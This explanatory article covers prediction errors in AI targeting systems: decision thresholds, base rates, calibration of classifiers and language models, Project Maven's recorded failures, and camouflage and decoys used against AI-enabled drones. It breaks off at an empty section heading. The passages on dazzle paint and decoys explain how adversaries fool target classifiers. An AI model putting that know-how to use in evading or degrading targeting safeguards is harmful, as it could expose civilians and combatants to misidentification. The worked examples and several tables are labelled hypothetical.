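# AI prediction errors in autonomous weapons and the limits of AI in strategic decisions

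## Prediction, judgement and action in military decisions

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify targets in drone footage, sort intelligence reports, steer weapons that have lost contact with their pilots and, increasingly, draft options for commanders. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in many examples and applies them to new cases. The output is a prediction, for example that a shape in a photograph is a tank, that a man on a roof is a fighter or that a ship carries weapons. Some of these predictions are wrong. An error that wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time in a photo archive can kill people who had no part in the fighting if a weapon acts on it.

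Disagreement about military AI concerns both targeting and command. In targeting, people dispute how often the predictions fail in combat and whether the people who are supposed to check them catch the failures. The dispute about command is over whether AI could reliably choose when to escalate a war or what to fight it for. People on all sides speak of "AI decisions" as if a decision were a single thing, which causes a good deal of confusion.

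### The four parts of a decision

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, divides any decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Goldfarb works on the economics of AI, and Lindsay on how militaries use information technology.

Data is incoming information about the world. They define prediction, in the statistician's sense, as "the process of filling in missing information" from the data at hand. This is broader than the everyday meaning, because it includes identifying an object in a photograph, where the missing information is what the object is, as well as guessing where a convoy will be tomorrow. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth, and so which risks to accept and which action to take. Economists would call this specifying the payoffs, such as how good it would be to destroy an enemy vehicle, how bad to hit a farmer's lorry instead,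 and how bad to let the enemy vehicle drive on. Action carries out the choice and changes the world, which produces new data.

Soldiers call this cycle the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Goldfarb and Lindsay match data with observing, prediction with orienting, judgement with deciding, and action with acting. The match is loose because, as they acknowledge, these words have other meanings elsewhere, and in any real headquarters the four activities run at the same time and feed back into each other. It still helps to know which of the four a machine is doing.

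In a hypothetical example, a drone flies along a valley road and its camera records an image. The image is the data, a grid of brightness and colour values with a time and a position attached. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, labels the image "armoured vehicle" with a score of 0.93 out of 1. This is the prediction. The judgement is a rule that an officer approved before the flight, which tells the drone to fire on armoured vehicles in this valley tonight if the score is above 0.9. The drone fires, which is the action, and its camera records the smoke.

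The 0.9 in that rule looks like an engineering setting, but it contains a view about what lives are worth. Suppose the officer thinks that hitting the wrong vehicle is nine times as bad as hitting a real enemy vehicle is good, and counts holding fire as zero. Write *p* for the probability that the label is right and *G* for the value of a correct hit. The expected value of firing is then *pG* − (1 − *p*) × 9*G*, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. An officer who thought the wrong hit ninety-nine times as bad would need 0.99. No number of additional photographs would tell either officer whether the right figure is nine or ninety-nine. (The sum also takes it for granted that a score of 0.9 means a label is right nine times in ten, and with real classifiers that is often false.)

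If an autonomous weapon hits a school bus instead of a tank, the fault could lie in the input data, the prediction, the judgement or the action, and better software can fix only some of these faults. Dust may have covered the lens, the classifier may have mislabelled a clear image, the officer may have set the confidence threshold for firing too low, or the missile may have missed a real tank and hit the bus behind it.

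Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that a machine can run the whole chain from prediction to action only if people can state the judgement in advance. If they can define exactly when to act, one human judgement can cover thousands of cases, and authority tends to move up to whoever writes the rule. Where cases differ too much for that, someone has to judge each prediction as it arrives, and authority spreads down to the people who see it. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, so a program that diagnoses accurately leaves the doctor little to add. With diabetes or depression, the right treatment varies so much between patients that the doctor still has to choose.

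Their wider thesis comes from the economics of complements. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Similarly, when machine learning makes prediction cheaper, organisations make more predictions and need more human judgement about what is worth acting on. Militaries saw a similar effect when engines and long-range guns mechanised action, and again when digital sensors and networks mechanised much of the observing. Both changes put more strain on the parts of the decision cycle that people still performed. Precision weapons let smaller forces do the work of mass bombing, but choosing the aim points took more elaborate command and bigger headquarters. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), warns that good data and clear judgement, which become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper, may be missing in war.

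### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that gives people predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. The same classifier, with the same accuracy, can be used in either. In the valley example, the drone was an autonomous weapon because nobody chose that particular vehicle. If the software had sent the image and the label to an operator's screen and waited, it would have been decision support. People using an autonomous weapon make a judgement about a whole class of objects before the software makes its prediction, whereas people using decision support make a judgement about one object afterwards.

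Autonomous weapons are older than the current wave of AI. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. People decide to launch a Harpy but then cannot control which radar it hits. A more recent example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025. It reportedly uses AI to find, select and strike targets even where jamming has cut the radio link.

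The best-known decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted targeting and command software, built by the American company Palantir. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as software for intelligence and targeting, and reports that the Pentagon made it a formal long-term programme in March 2026. Analysts and commanders review what the software has found or suggested before a person decides whether to order a strike.

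Many weapons fall between these two. The Pentagon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, sorts weapons by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets rather than by how sophisticated the machinery is:

| Pentagon category | Common name | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | human in the loop | selects the target or a specific group of targets; the weapon then engages it |
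| Operator-supervised autonomous | human on the loop | watches, and can halt an attack |
| Autonomous | human out of the loop | activates the weapon, after which it selects and engages by itself |

The same weapon can move between rows of this table without any change to its hardware. Anduril, an American weapons company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", who can step in while the drone runs the whole mission. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. Just Security concludes that autonomy is partly a choice by the military that fields the weapon. The level of autonomy can also be hard for outsiders to verify, since the difference may lie in a setting or a standing order.

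*Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a marked area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop because it picks its own targets while it is on, even though a commander can turn it off. The entry says much the same of Phalanx, the US Navy's close-defence gun, and of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. People can monitor both systems, but not nearly as fast as the systems operate.

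American policy does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025) calls that requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but doesn't require manual control. An officer could satisfy the policy by approving a rule before the flight.

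### Disputes over the definition

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divide definitions of autonomous weapons into two groups. The "standard" view, which the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share, requires only that the weapon can select and engage targets without human input. It covers landmines and decades-old missile interceptors as well as the newest drones. The "demanding" view adds conditions. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say truthfully that it had no such weapons. Some scholars require that the weapon be able to change its own internal states, and perhaps its own rules, as it operates. Lundgren and Wood reply that existing law forbids fielding such a weapon because nobody could test it properly beforehand,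 so adopting this definition would settle the debate over a ban in advance. Their objection has merit, and the standard view is also more useful for studying errors, because a wrong prediction does the same damage whether the software is simple or complex.

Delegations to the United Nations expert group in Geneva had a similar debate in 2025 over whether "identify" belonged next to "select and engage", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts. The chair's draft of June 2026, quoted in Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), includes the word and covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening.

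Defining what counts as selecting a target is harder. The Pentagon lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security suggests that "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad, though the Pentagon has never said how narrow the group must be. The chair in Geneva drew a similar line in a session that the United Nations transcribed. People do the selecting if they determine the group themselves when planning the attack, but the system does it if they name only a class and leave the system to find its members. On that reading, the valley drone is plainly autonomous.

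In practice, prediction and judgement quickly become hard to separate. In a hypothetical case published in Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. The officer selected the formation as the target, but it has since broken up, and any match between a single tank and the earlier sighting is a new prediction.

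CSIS raises a different objection. It argues that software that assigns targets and tells drones when to strike is itself the autonomous weapon, and that everyone is focusing on the wrong object. The Pentagon's policy currently doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons.

### Tactical and strategic decisions

In the valley drone example, whether to fire on the vehicle now is a tactical decision, meaning that it is about how to fight a particular engagement. Strategic decisions are about the aims of a war or crisis and the force used to pursue them, such as whether to escalate, accept a ceasefire, or be in the valley at all.

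Goldfarb and Lindsay treat judgement as central to command. Commanders define the mission, manage operations and motivate their people. Defining the mission means setting the objectives and limits, including the rules of engagement, which state when troops may use force. This task is the purest case of judgement, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to be of little help with it. Managing operations combines judgement with prediction, so they accept that AI may help there.

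Whether a decision is tactical or strategic depends on what someone is choosing, not on how large the consequences are. Goldfarb and Lindsay cite the "strategic corporal", US Marine general Charles Krulak's term for a junior soldier whose action on one street can change the politics of a whole war. Misidentifying a vehicle can have the same effect. It is still a tactical error, though it may force someone else to make a strategic decision within hours.

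### Which tasks suit machines

Goldfarb and Lindsay then sort military tasks into four categories, based on whether there is plenty of relevant and reliable data and whether the judgement is difficult or people can define it in advance.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage. Example: logistics and administration | Automation is risky. Example: targeting error |
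| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together. Example: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage. Example: strategy and command |

Supplying spare parts involves good data and a clear goal. Peacetime bureaucracies keep long records of what breaks and when, and everyone agrees that parts should arrive on time. Intelligence work also has plenty of data, often too much, but what matters in it changes with the mission, so people have to keep guiding and auditing the software. When the goal is clear but the data is poor, a machine will carry out its instructions based on bad predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay's example is an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops after a false positive, meaning it has wrongly labelled them as targets. Strategy and command have neither good data nor settled goals.

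Goldfarb and Lindsay placed the tasks in the table by reasoning rather than measurement, in 2020, before chatbots could write a passable campaign plan. Tasks can also change cells. An enemy who learns what the software recognises will try to look like something else, and plentiful data then becomes sparse. Targeting may not belong securely in the top row, because the rule for the valley drone is no longer "defined" once an ambulance parks beside the tank.

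One disputed claim about military AI, at the top right, is that automated targeting is dangerous when the data is poor. This is mostly a claim about prediction, which people can check by counting errors. The other, at the bottom right, is that AI cannot reliably exercise strategic judgement. Brenner (2026) argues for a version of this claim in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expecting AI to improve strategic planning but holding that nobody can rely on it for judgement. This claim is harder to test because people who disagree about what a war is for will also disagree about which decisions in it were mistakes.

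## How a target classifier makes errors

The valley drone's classifier outputs a number rather than a yes or no, and many of its errors come from how it computes that number. The classifier, usually a neural network, multiplies the brightness values in the camera's image by weights (numbers adjusted during training), adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. Early layers tend to respond to edges, and later ones to shapes such as a wheel or a gun barrel. The last layer produces one total for each category.

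Suppose the totals are 4.5 for "military" and 1.0 for "civilian". The softmax formula raises the constant *e* to the power of each total, then divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives scores that add up to 1. Since *e* to the power of 4.5 is about 90 and *e* is about 2.7, the score for "military" is 90/92.7, or about 0.97.

The classifier's scores may not behave like probabilities, even though they look like them. Training pushes the score for the correct label towards 1 on images with known answers, and a large network's scores on those images can keep rising without the network getting better at new ones. The scores also have to add up to 1 whatever the image shows. If it shows a haystack and "haystack" isn't a category, the network still divides the whole score between "military" and "civilian".

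A threshold then turns the score into a label. With a threshold of 0.9, a vehicle scoring 0.91 and one scoring 0.99 both become "target", and one scoring 0.89 becomes "not target". Software can score people too. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes an Israeli military tool called Lavender that rates people in Gaza on their suspected affiliation with armed groups, in order to label them as military targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the Israeli military likely has a threshold for when a strike is warranted.

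### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a civilian vehicle that the system flags as a target, and a false negative is a real target that it misses. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a vehicle reduces false negatives but increases false positives, because the scores of targets and civilian vehicles overlap. For example, a tank under camouflage netting might score 0.6 and a farmer's lorry with a long pipe on its roof 0.8. At any threshold low enough to flag the tank, the system also flags the lorry. Reducing the overlap requires a better classifier or better images.

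Whether false alarms or missed targets matter more depends on what happens after the classifier flags something. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which tested software that looks for malicious commands on computers, accepts extra false alarms to avoid missing attacks because human analysts can sift through the alarms. That is sensible when a false alarm takes an analyst five minutes to check. No analyst checks an autonomous weapon's flags, so its false alarms lead to strikes on things that are not targets.

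### Why most flagged vehicles can be civilian

Suppose a system watches 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military targets and the rest are civilian. The base rate, or share of targets among everything the system looks at, is 1%. The system detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian vehicles. It therefore flags 95 targets and 198 civilian vehicles (2% of 9,900). Only 95 of the 293 flagged vehicles, or 32%, are targets.

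The manufacturer could truthfully call this system 98% accurate. It labels 95 military and 9,702 civilian vehicles correctly, which makes 9,797 out of 10,000. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from leaving ordinary traffic alone, and a broken system that never flagged anything would score 99%. What a commander needs to know is how likely a vehicle is to be military once the system has flagged it. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and the base rate appears in it twice:

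P(military | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.32

If half of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the same system would flag 4,750 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, so 98% of its flags would be right. A test on equal numbers of tanks and lorries is therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform on a road with mostly civilian traffic.

Psychologists call ignoring the base rate the base-rate fallacy. Computer security researchers have known about it since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson warned that intrusion detectors would overwhelm their users with false alarms. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) of the US Army Research Laboratory argues that people still don't understand how low the false-alarm rate has to be. He says most machine-learning detectors raise about one false alarm per hundred harmless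 events, and a rare few raise one per thousand. In the vehicle example, the rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05%, or one in two thousand, for 95% of the flags to be real.

Raising the threshold is another way to do this. The middle row below is the system just described, and the other two rows show how it might perform at different thresholds. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Threshold | Real targets flagged | Real targets missed | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are real |
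|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 990 | 9% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 20 | 78% |

Even the high threshold, which lets 30 enemy vehicles go, leaves more than one flag in five wrong.

### When a strike is worth the risk

To choose among those rows, someone has to put a value on the outcomes, as the officer in the valley did. That officer's sum works for any pair of values. Let *B* be the value of a correct strike, *C* the cost of a wrong one and *p* the probability that the vehicle is a real target. A shot is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, which is above zero only when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the general rule:

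fire only when *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

For the valley officer *C* was 9*B*, hence the drone's threshold of 0.9. If *C* is 19*B*, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95.

Better sensors and more training images can improve the prediction, *p*, but *B* and *C* remain human judgements. *B* should include whatever harm the enemy vehicle would do if it drove on, so a rocket launcher about to fire on a town justifies a lower threshold than a parked fuel truck. Steven Fino, a US Air Force officer, asks in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines* what error rate is acceptable and who determines it. Someone always determines it, even if only by default. An engineer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 because it gave the best test results has implied that the harm of killing the wrong people is no greater than the benefit of hitting the right target.

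With *C* at 19*B*, firing at all 293 flagged vehicles would lose an average of about 12.5*B* per shot. If a second sensor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 real targets and only about 4 of the 198 civilian vehicles. About 96% of the vehicles that both sensors flagged would then be real targets, which just satisfies the rule. RUSI similarly recommends corroborating an identification with phone signals or human sources unless the model's certainty is near 100%.

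The second check also doubles the number of missed targets, from five to about ten. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes the same trade-off for a weapon that attacks only if operator and machine both regard an object as unprotected. The weapon hits a protected object, such as a hospital, only if both are wrong, but a mistake by either one is enough to spare a legitimate target. Independent errors are also hard to achieve, because two classifiers trained on the same photographs will tend to mistake the same lorry for a launcher.

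### Calibration

The firing rule works only if *p* is accurate. Suppose that *C* is 19*B* and the system reports 0.97 for a vehicle. If 97% of vehicles with that score are military, each shot is worth an average of 0.97*B* − 0.03 × 19*B*, or 0.4*B*. If only 80% are, each shot is worth an average of 0.8*B* − 0.2 × 19*B*, or −3*B*. The screen shows 0.97 in both cases, which is above the firing threshold of 0.95.

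Calibration is how well a system's stated confidence matches the share of its predictions that are right. A perfectly calibrated system is right 80% of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.8. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. A value of 0.05 means that stated confidence is off by five percentage points on average.

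Real targeting software has done much worse than the hypothetical system. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 news report, describes an experimental US Air Force classifier that was right about 25% of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson said "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and attributed its errors to training on the wrong data. An operator who saw only the confidence score would have had no reason to doubt the classifier.

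Image-analysis software can be well calibrated. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compares systems that label every pixel of a satellite scene by combining ordinary images with radar. One older system often gave high confidence to wrong labels and another was underconfident, while several newer ones were close to perfectly calibrated.

Engineers can also correct the scores afterwards. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw totals by a constant, chosen by comparing scores with the correct answers on images kept out of training. Dividing 4.5 and 1.0 by 2.5, for example, changes the score from 0.97 to 0.80. The correction holds for images like those used to choose the constant, but conditions in war often differ from the data a model was built or tested on. This difference is called distribution shift, and *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence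 that calibration gets significantly worse under it.

A calibrated system can still be useless for identifying targets. If it gave each of the 10,000 vehicles a 1% chance of being military, its calibration error would be zero, but its scores would not help anyone tell which vehicles were military. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones, as a separate requirement.

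### How language models get things wrong

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produce errors of a different form. A language model predicts which word or part of a word is likely to come next, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose an analyst asks what a freighter is carrying, and the answer is in neither the training data nor the documents the analyst supplied. The most likely continuation may still be a fluent sentence about missile parts. This fabrication, or "hallucination", is a prediction error in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense because the model filled in missing information incorrectly.

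A sentence written by a language model comes with no usable probability that it is true. The model computes a probability for each word, but this measures how likely the wording is rather than how likely the claim is to be true. "The ship is carrying missile parts" and "there are missile components on board" make the same claim but would get different probabilities. A false sentence in an intelligence summary looks just like the true ones around it. A classifier's mistake at least has a score and falls within a fixed set of categories, so testers can count how often each label is wrong.

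An analyst can ask the model how confident it is, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the reply is only more generated text, which reflects how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. This objection is strongest for small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under simple prompting, whether or not the answer is correct.

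But a model may contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Reading that signal and steering the stated confidence to match it improved calibration four- to sevenfold. Miscalibration therefore looks at least partly fixable, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which a military customer may not have.

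### How well calibrated current models are

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence is more informative in larger models. It tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.069, not far behind the 0.053 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 0.344. It answered 55% of the questions correctly, far above the 25% expected from guessing, but its probabilities were so misleading that it was one of five models to score worse than a system that guessed at random and reported 25% each time.

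Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then gave the probability that the guess was within a set number of years of the actual age. American life tables supplied the true probability. With a one-year margin, the hardest version, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. The models tended to become underconfident as the task got easier. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this test than ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150.

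The same model can be much worse calibrated on harder questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a calibration error of about 9 percentage points on ConfidenceBench, but the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists its error as 51 points on that exam's 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Some of the difference comes from the test, because its formula penalises large gaps between confidence and accuracy more heavily and its designers picked questions that earlier models had got wrong. The best score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is 54.8% correct, with a calibration error of 39 points. Errors were above 80 points when the test began, but an error of 39 would still make the firing rule meaningless.

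A model that cannot give a reliable probability might still decline to answer when it lacks the information. Most tests discourage this by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. That amounts to setting *C* to zero in the firing rule, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, instead took away a point for each wrong answer and gave zero for declining. That sets *C* equal to *B*, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Only three of the 36 models initially tested scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

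Scores have risen a lot since. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong. If the penalty for each wrong answer were 19 points, as in the targeting example, the same answers would score 79 − 12 × 19, or −149. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model had no search tools and might decline more questions if told about the heavier penalty. Still, an error rate that is excellent for general use can be far too high where mistakes can kill people.

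Published hallucination rates need to be read as carefully as a claim of "98% accurate". Artificial Analysis counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right, so even a very knowledgeable model can have a high rate. On that measure, Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the launch announcement that OpenAI's own figure for Astra was 4.2% early in the afternoon and 2% about three hours later.

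## Why error rates rise in war

The hypothetical system that watched 10,000 vehicles had error rates like those a manufacturer measures in a test, but error rates tend to be higher in war. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) attributes this to problems with data. To perform as intended, an autonomous system must collect data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers built and tested it on. In war, smoke and jamming leave gaps in the data, the enemy plants false information, and the fighting moves to places that nobody photographed beforehand. Holland Michel concludes that some failures are inevitable but nobody can predict which ones, and so calls them "known unknowns".

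### Weather, terrain and new equipment

Engineers measure a classifier's accuracy on a test set, a batch of images held back from the training data. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that this accuracy carries over to new images only if they resemble the training data. A deployed classifier doesn't normally learn from its mistakes, because engineers freeze its weights before release. If it mislabels tanks in the first snowfall, it will keep mislabelling them all winter unless someone retrains it.

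If every tank in the training images stood on sand, training may have set the weights so that sand around a vehicle adds to the total for "military". In the earlier softmax example, totals of 4.5 for "military" and 1.0 for "civilian" gave a score of 0.97. If 1.5 of the 4.5 came from the sand, the same tank on snow would have a "military" total of 3.0 and a score of 0.88, below the valley drone's threshold of 0.9. The same weights also raise the "military" total for a lorry parked on sand, so distribution shift can cause false positives as well as false negatives.

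*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different. Operators cannot always easily tell when performance has dropped.

The best-documented military case is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and led to the Maven Smart System. Early algorithms tested in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses, and a year later in Afghanistan the software labelled trees as people, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of a 2026 book on the programme by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) notes that more than half the detections in Somalia were wrong. Some models later improved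 to a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan, but the rate fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms also had to deal with snow and unfamiliar equipment. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms could not recognise Russian tanks or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were useless for checking whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

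### The published figures for Maven

In a widely circulated comparison, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's accuracy falls to 30% in snow. The news site Nordot gives these numbers, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the first two for "objects" in general. Both took them from Manson's February 2024 report for Bloomberg. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of that report, which describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. The software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, and soldiers confirmed the choice before the system alerted a rocket launcher.

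These numbers are now out of date, and they were incomplete even in 2024. They include no score for soldiers looking at snowy images, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the software and how much from the snow. They also leave out false alarms, so they don't show whether software that finds 60% of tanks wrongly flags one lorry or a thousand.

Newer evidence is mostly descriptive. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports that the system has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no recognition rate. It quantifies gains only in speed and staffing. In those exercises, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Recognition of ships seems to lag. The Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and in 2025 the team showed the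 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm for recognising a Chinese destroyer. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the algorithm worked only some of the time. She adds that automatic target recognition had not succeeded aboard the American drones she investigated. A splash of seawater can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with a single camera.

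*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine long after its arrival, which is the closest thing to a public false-alarm figure. At that rate, analysts searching 100 square kilometres would have to reject 1,000 false detections. Stadelmann and colleagues show how a low error rate per image patch can add up to frequent errors. Their example is an inspection system that is right about 95% of image patches and needs 30 patches to cover one item. The chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

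People make mistakes too, and they are sometimes slower than software. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the Maven team later ran the same video through the software, it detected the man in less than a second. Kraus reports that one team member told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The shepherd case supports that claim but the Philippines case doesn't, which suggests that whether the software outperforms a person depends on how similar the scene is to those it was trained on.

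### Scarce and badly labelled data

Training one Maven algorithm could take 10,000 images, each with an accurate label. An army can take that many photographs of its own tanks, but not of a vehicle that the enemy first uses in battle. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a curve that software fits through eleven known points. The curve follows the true line well where the points are close together, but it can stray far from that line across a wide gap, where there are no data to constrain it.

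The Maven team had access to several years of drone video, but it was stored in cupboards and was incompatible with current systems. When the team tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, it found that the hard drives on the navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The first people to label the data were volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent, and some of them scrawled expletives on the images in frustration. Commercial firms did better, though not uniformly. The American agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

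Correct data can also go out of date. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school an American missile hit in Minab, Iran, in 2026 had been inside a naval compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

The war in Ukraine has made some kinds of data plentiful. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of video from the war. The footage should greatly help a drone that targets Russian lorries in Ukraine. It is likely to help much less in the Taiwan Strait, because its value depends on how many images show the conditions of the next battle.

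Developers can fill some gaps in training data with simulated scenes, but a model may then perform well in simulation and badly in the real world. *A New Take on Modeling Simulation for Improved Autonomy*, from the Pentagon information centre DSIAC, calls this the "sim-to-real gap" and says that training in highly realistic simulations can take months or years.

### Camouflage and decoys

Photographs of Russian military lorries covered in zebra stripes appeared in late May 2026. Ukraine had been attacking supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front with drones including the American-made Hornet, which uses AI to help find targets. The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships, which made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's course. On a lorry, the stripes make the image unlike anything in the training data. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off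 AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) explains that if the paint distorts the lorry's appearance enough, the software's confidence may stay below the threshold for an attack.

The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this weakness brittleness, meaning a model relies on a few specific features and fails without them. The lab's Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that a person can easily see through the disguise. The stripes may make a lorry easier for human pilots to spot, so they make sense only where the Russians expect software to search for it.

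How well the paint works is unknown. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes a Russian blogger who doubted that it would affect modern algorithms. In the same article, Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, points out that thermal cameras detect engine heat, which stripes do not hide. Ukraine's developers have said little. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that supports defence technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but he declined to give specifics. He also said that a human always authorises strikes.

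Ukraine could retrain its software on striped lorries, but Marijan warns that training too aggressively on a pattern could lead the software to flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy illustrates the general problem with a model trained on military buses, which should recognise them from new angles and in new light but must not mistake school buses for them. Developers who broaden the category enough to detect disguised lorries risk flagging civilian ones too, and the Hornets search for targets on roads that both use.

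Camouflage mainly causes false negatives, while decoys are meant to cause false positives. Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Decoys like these waste the attacker's weapons and may harm nobody, but a decoy near a house puts the people inside at risk.

### Manipulated inputs and training data

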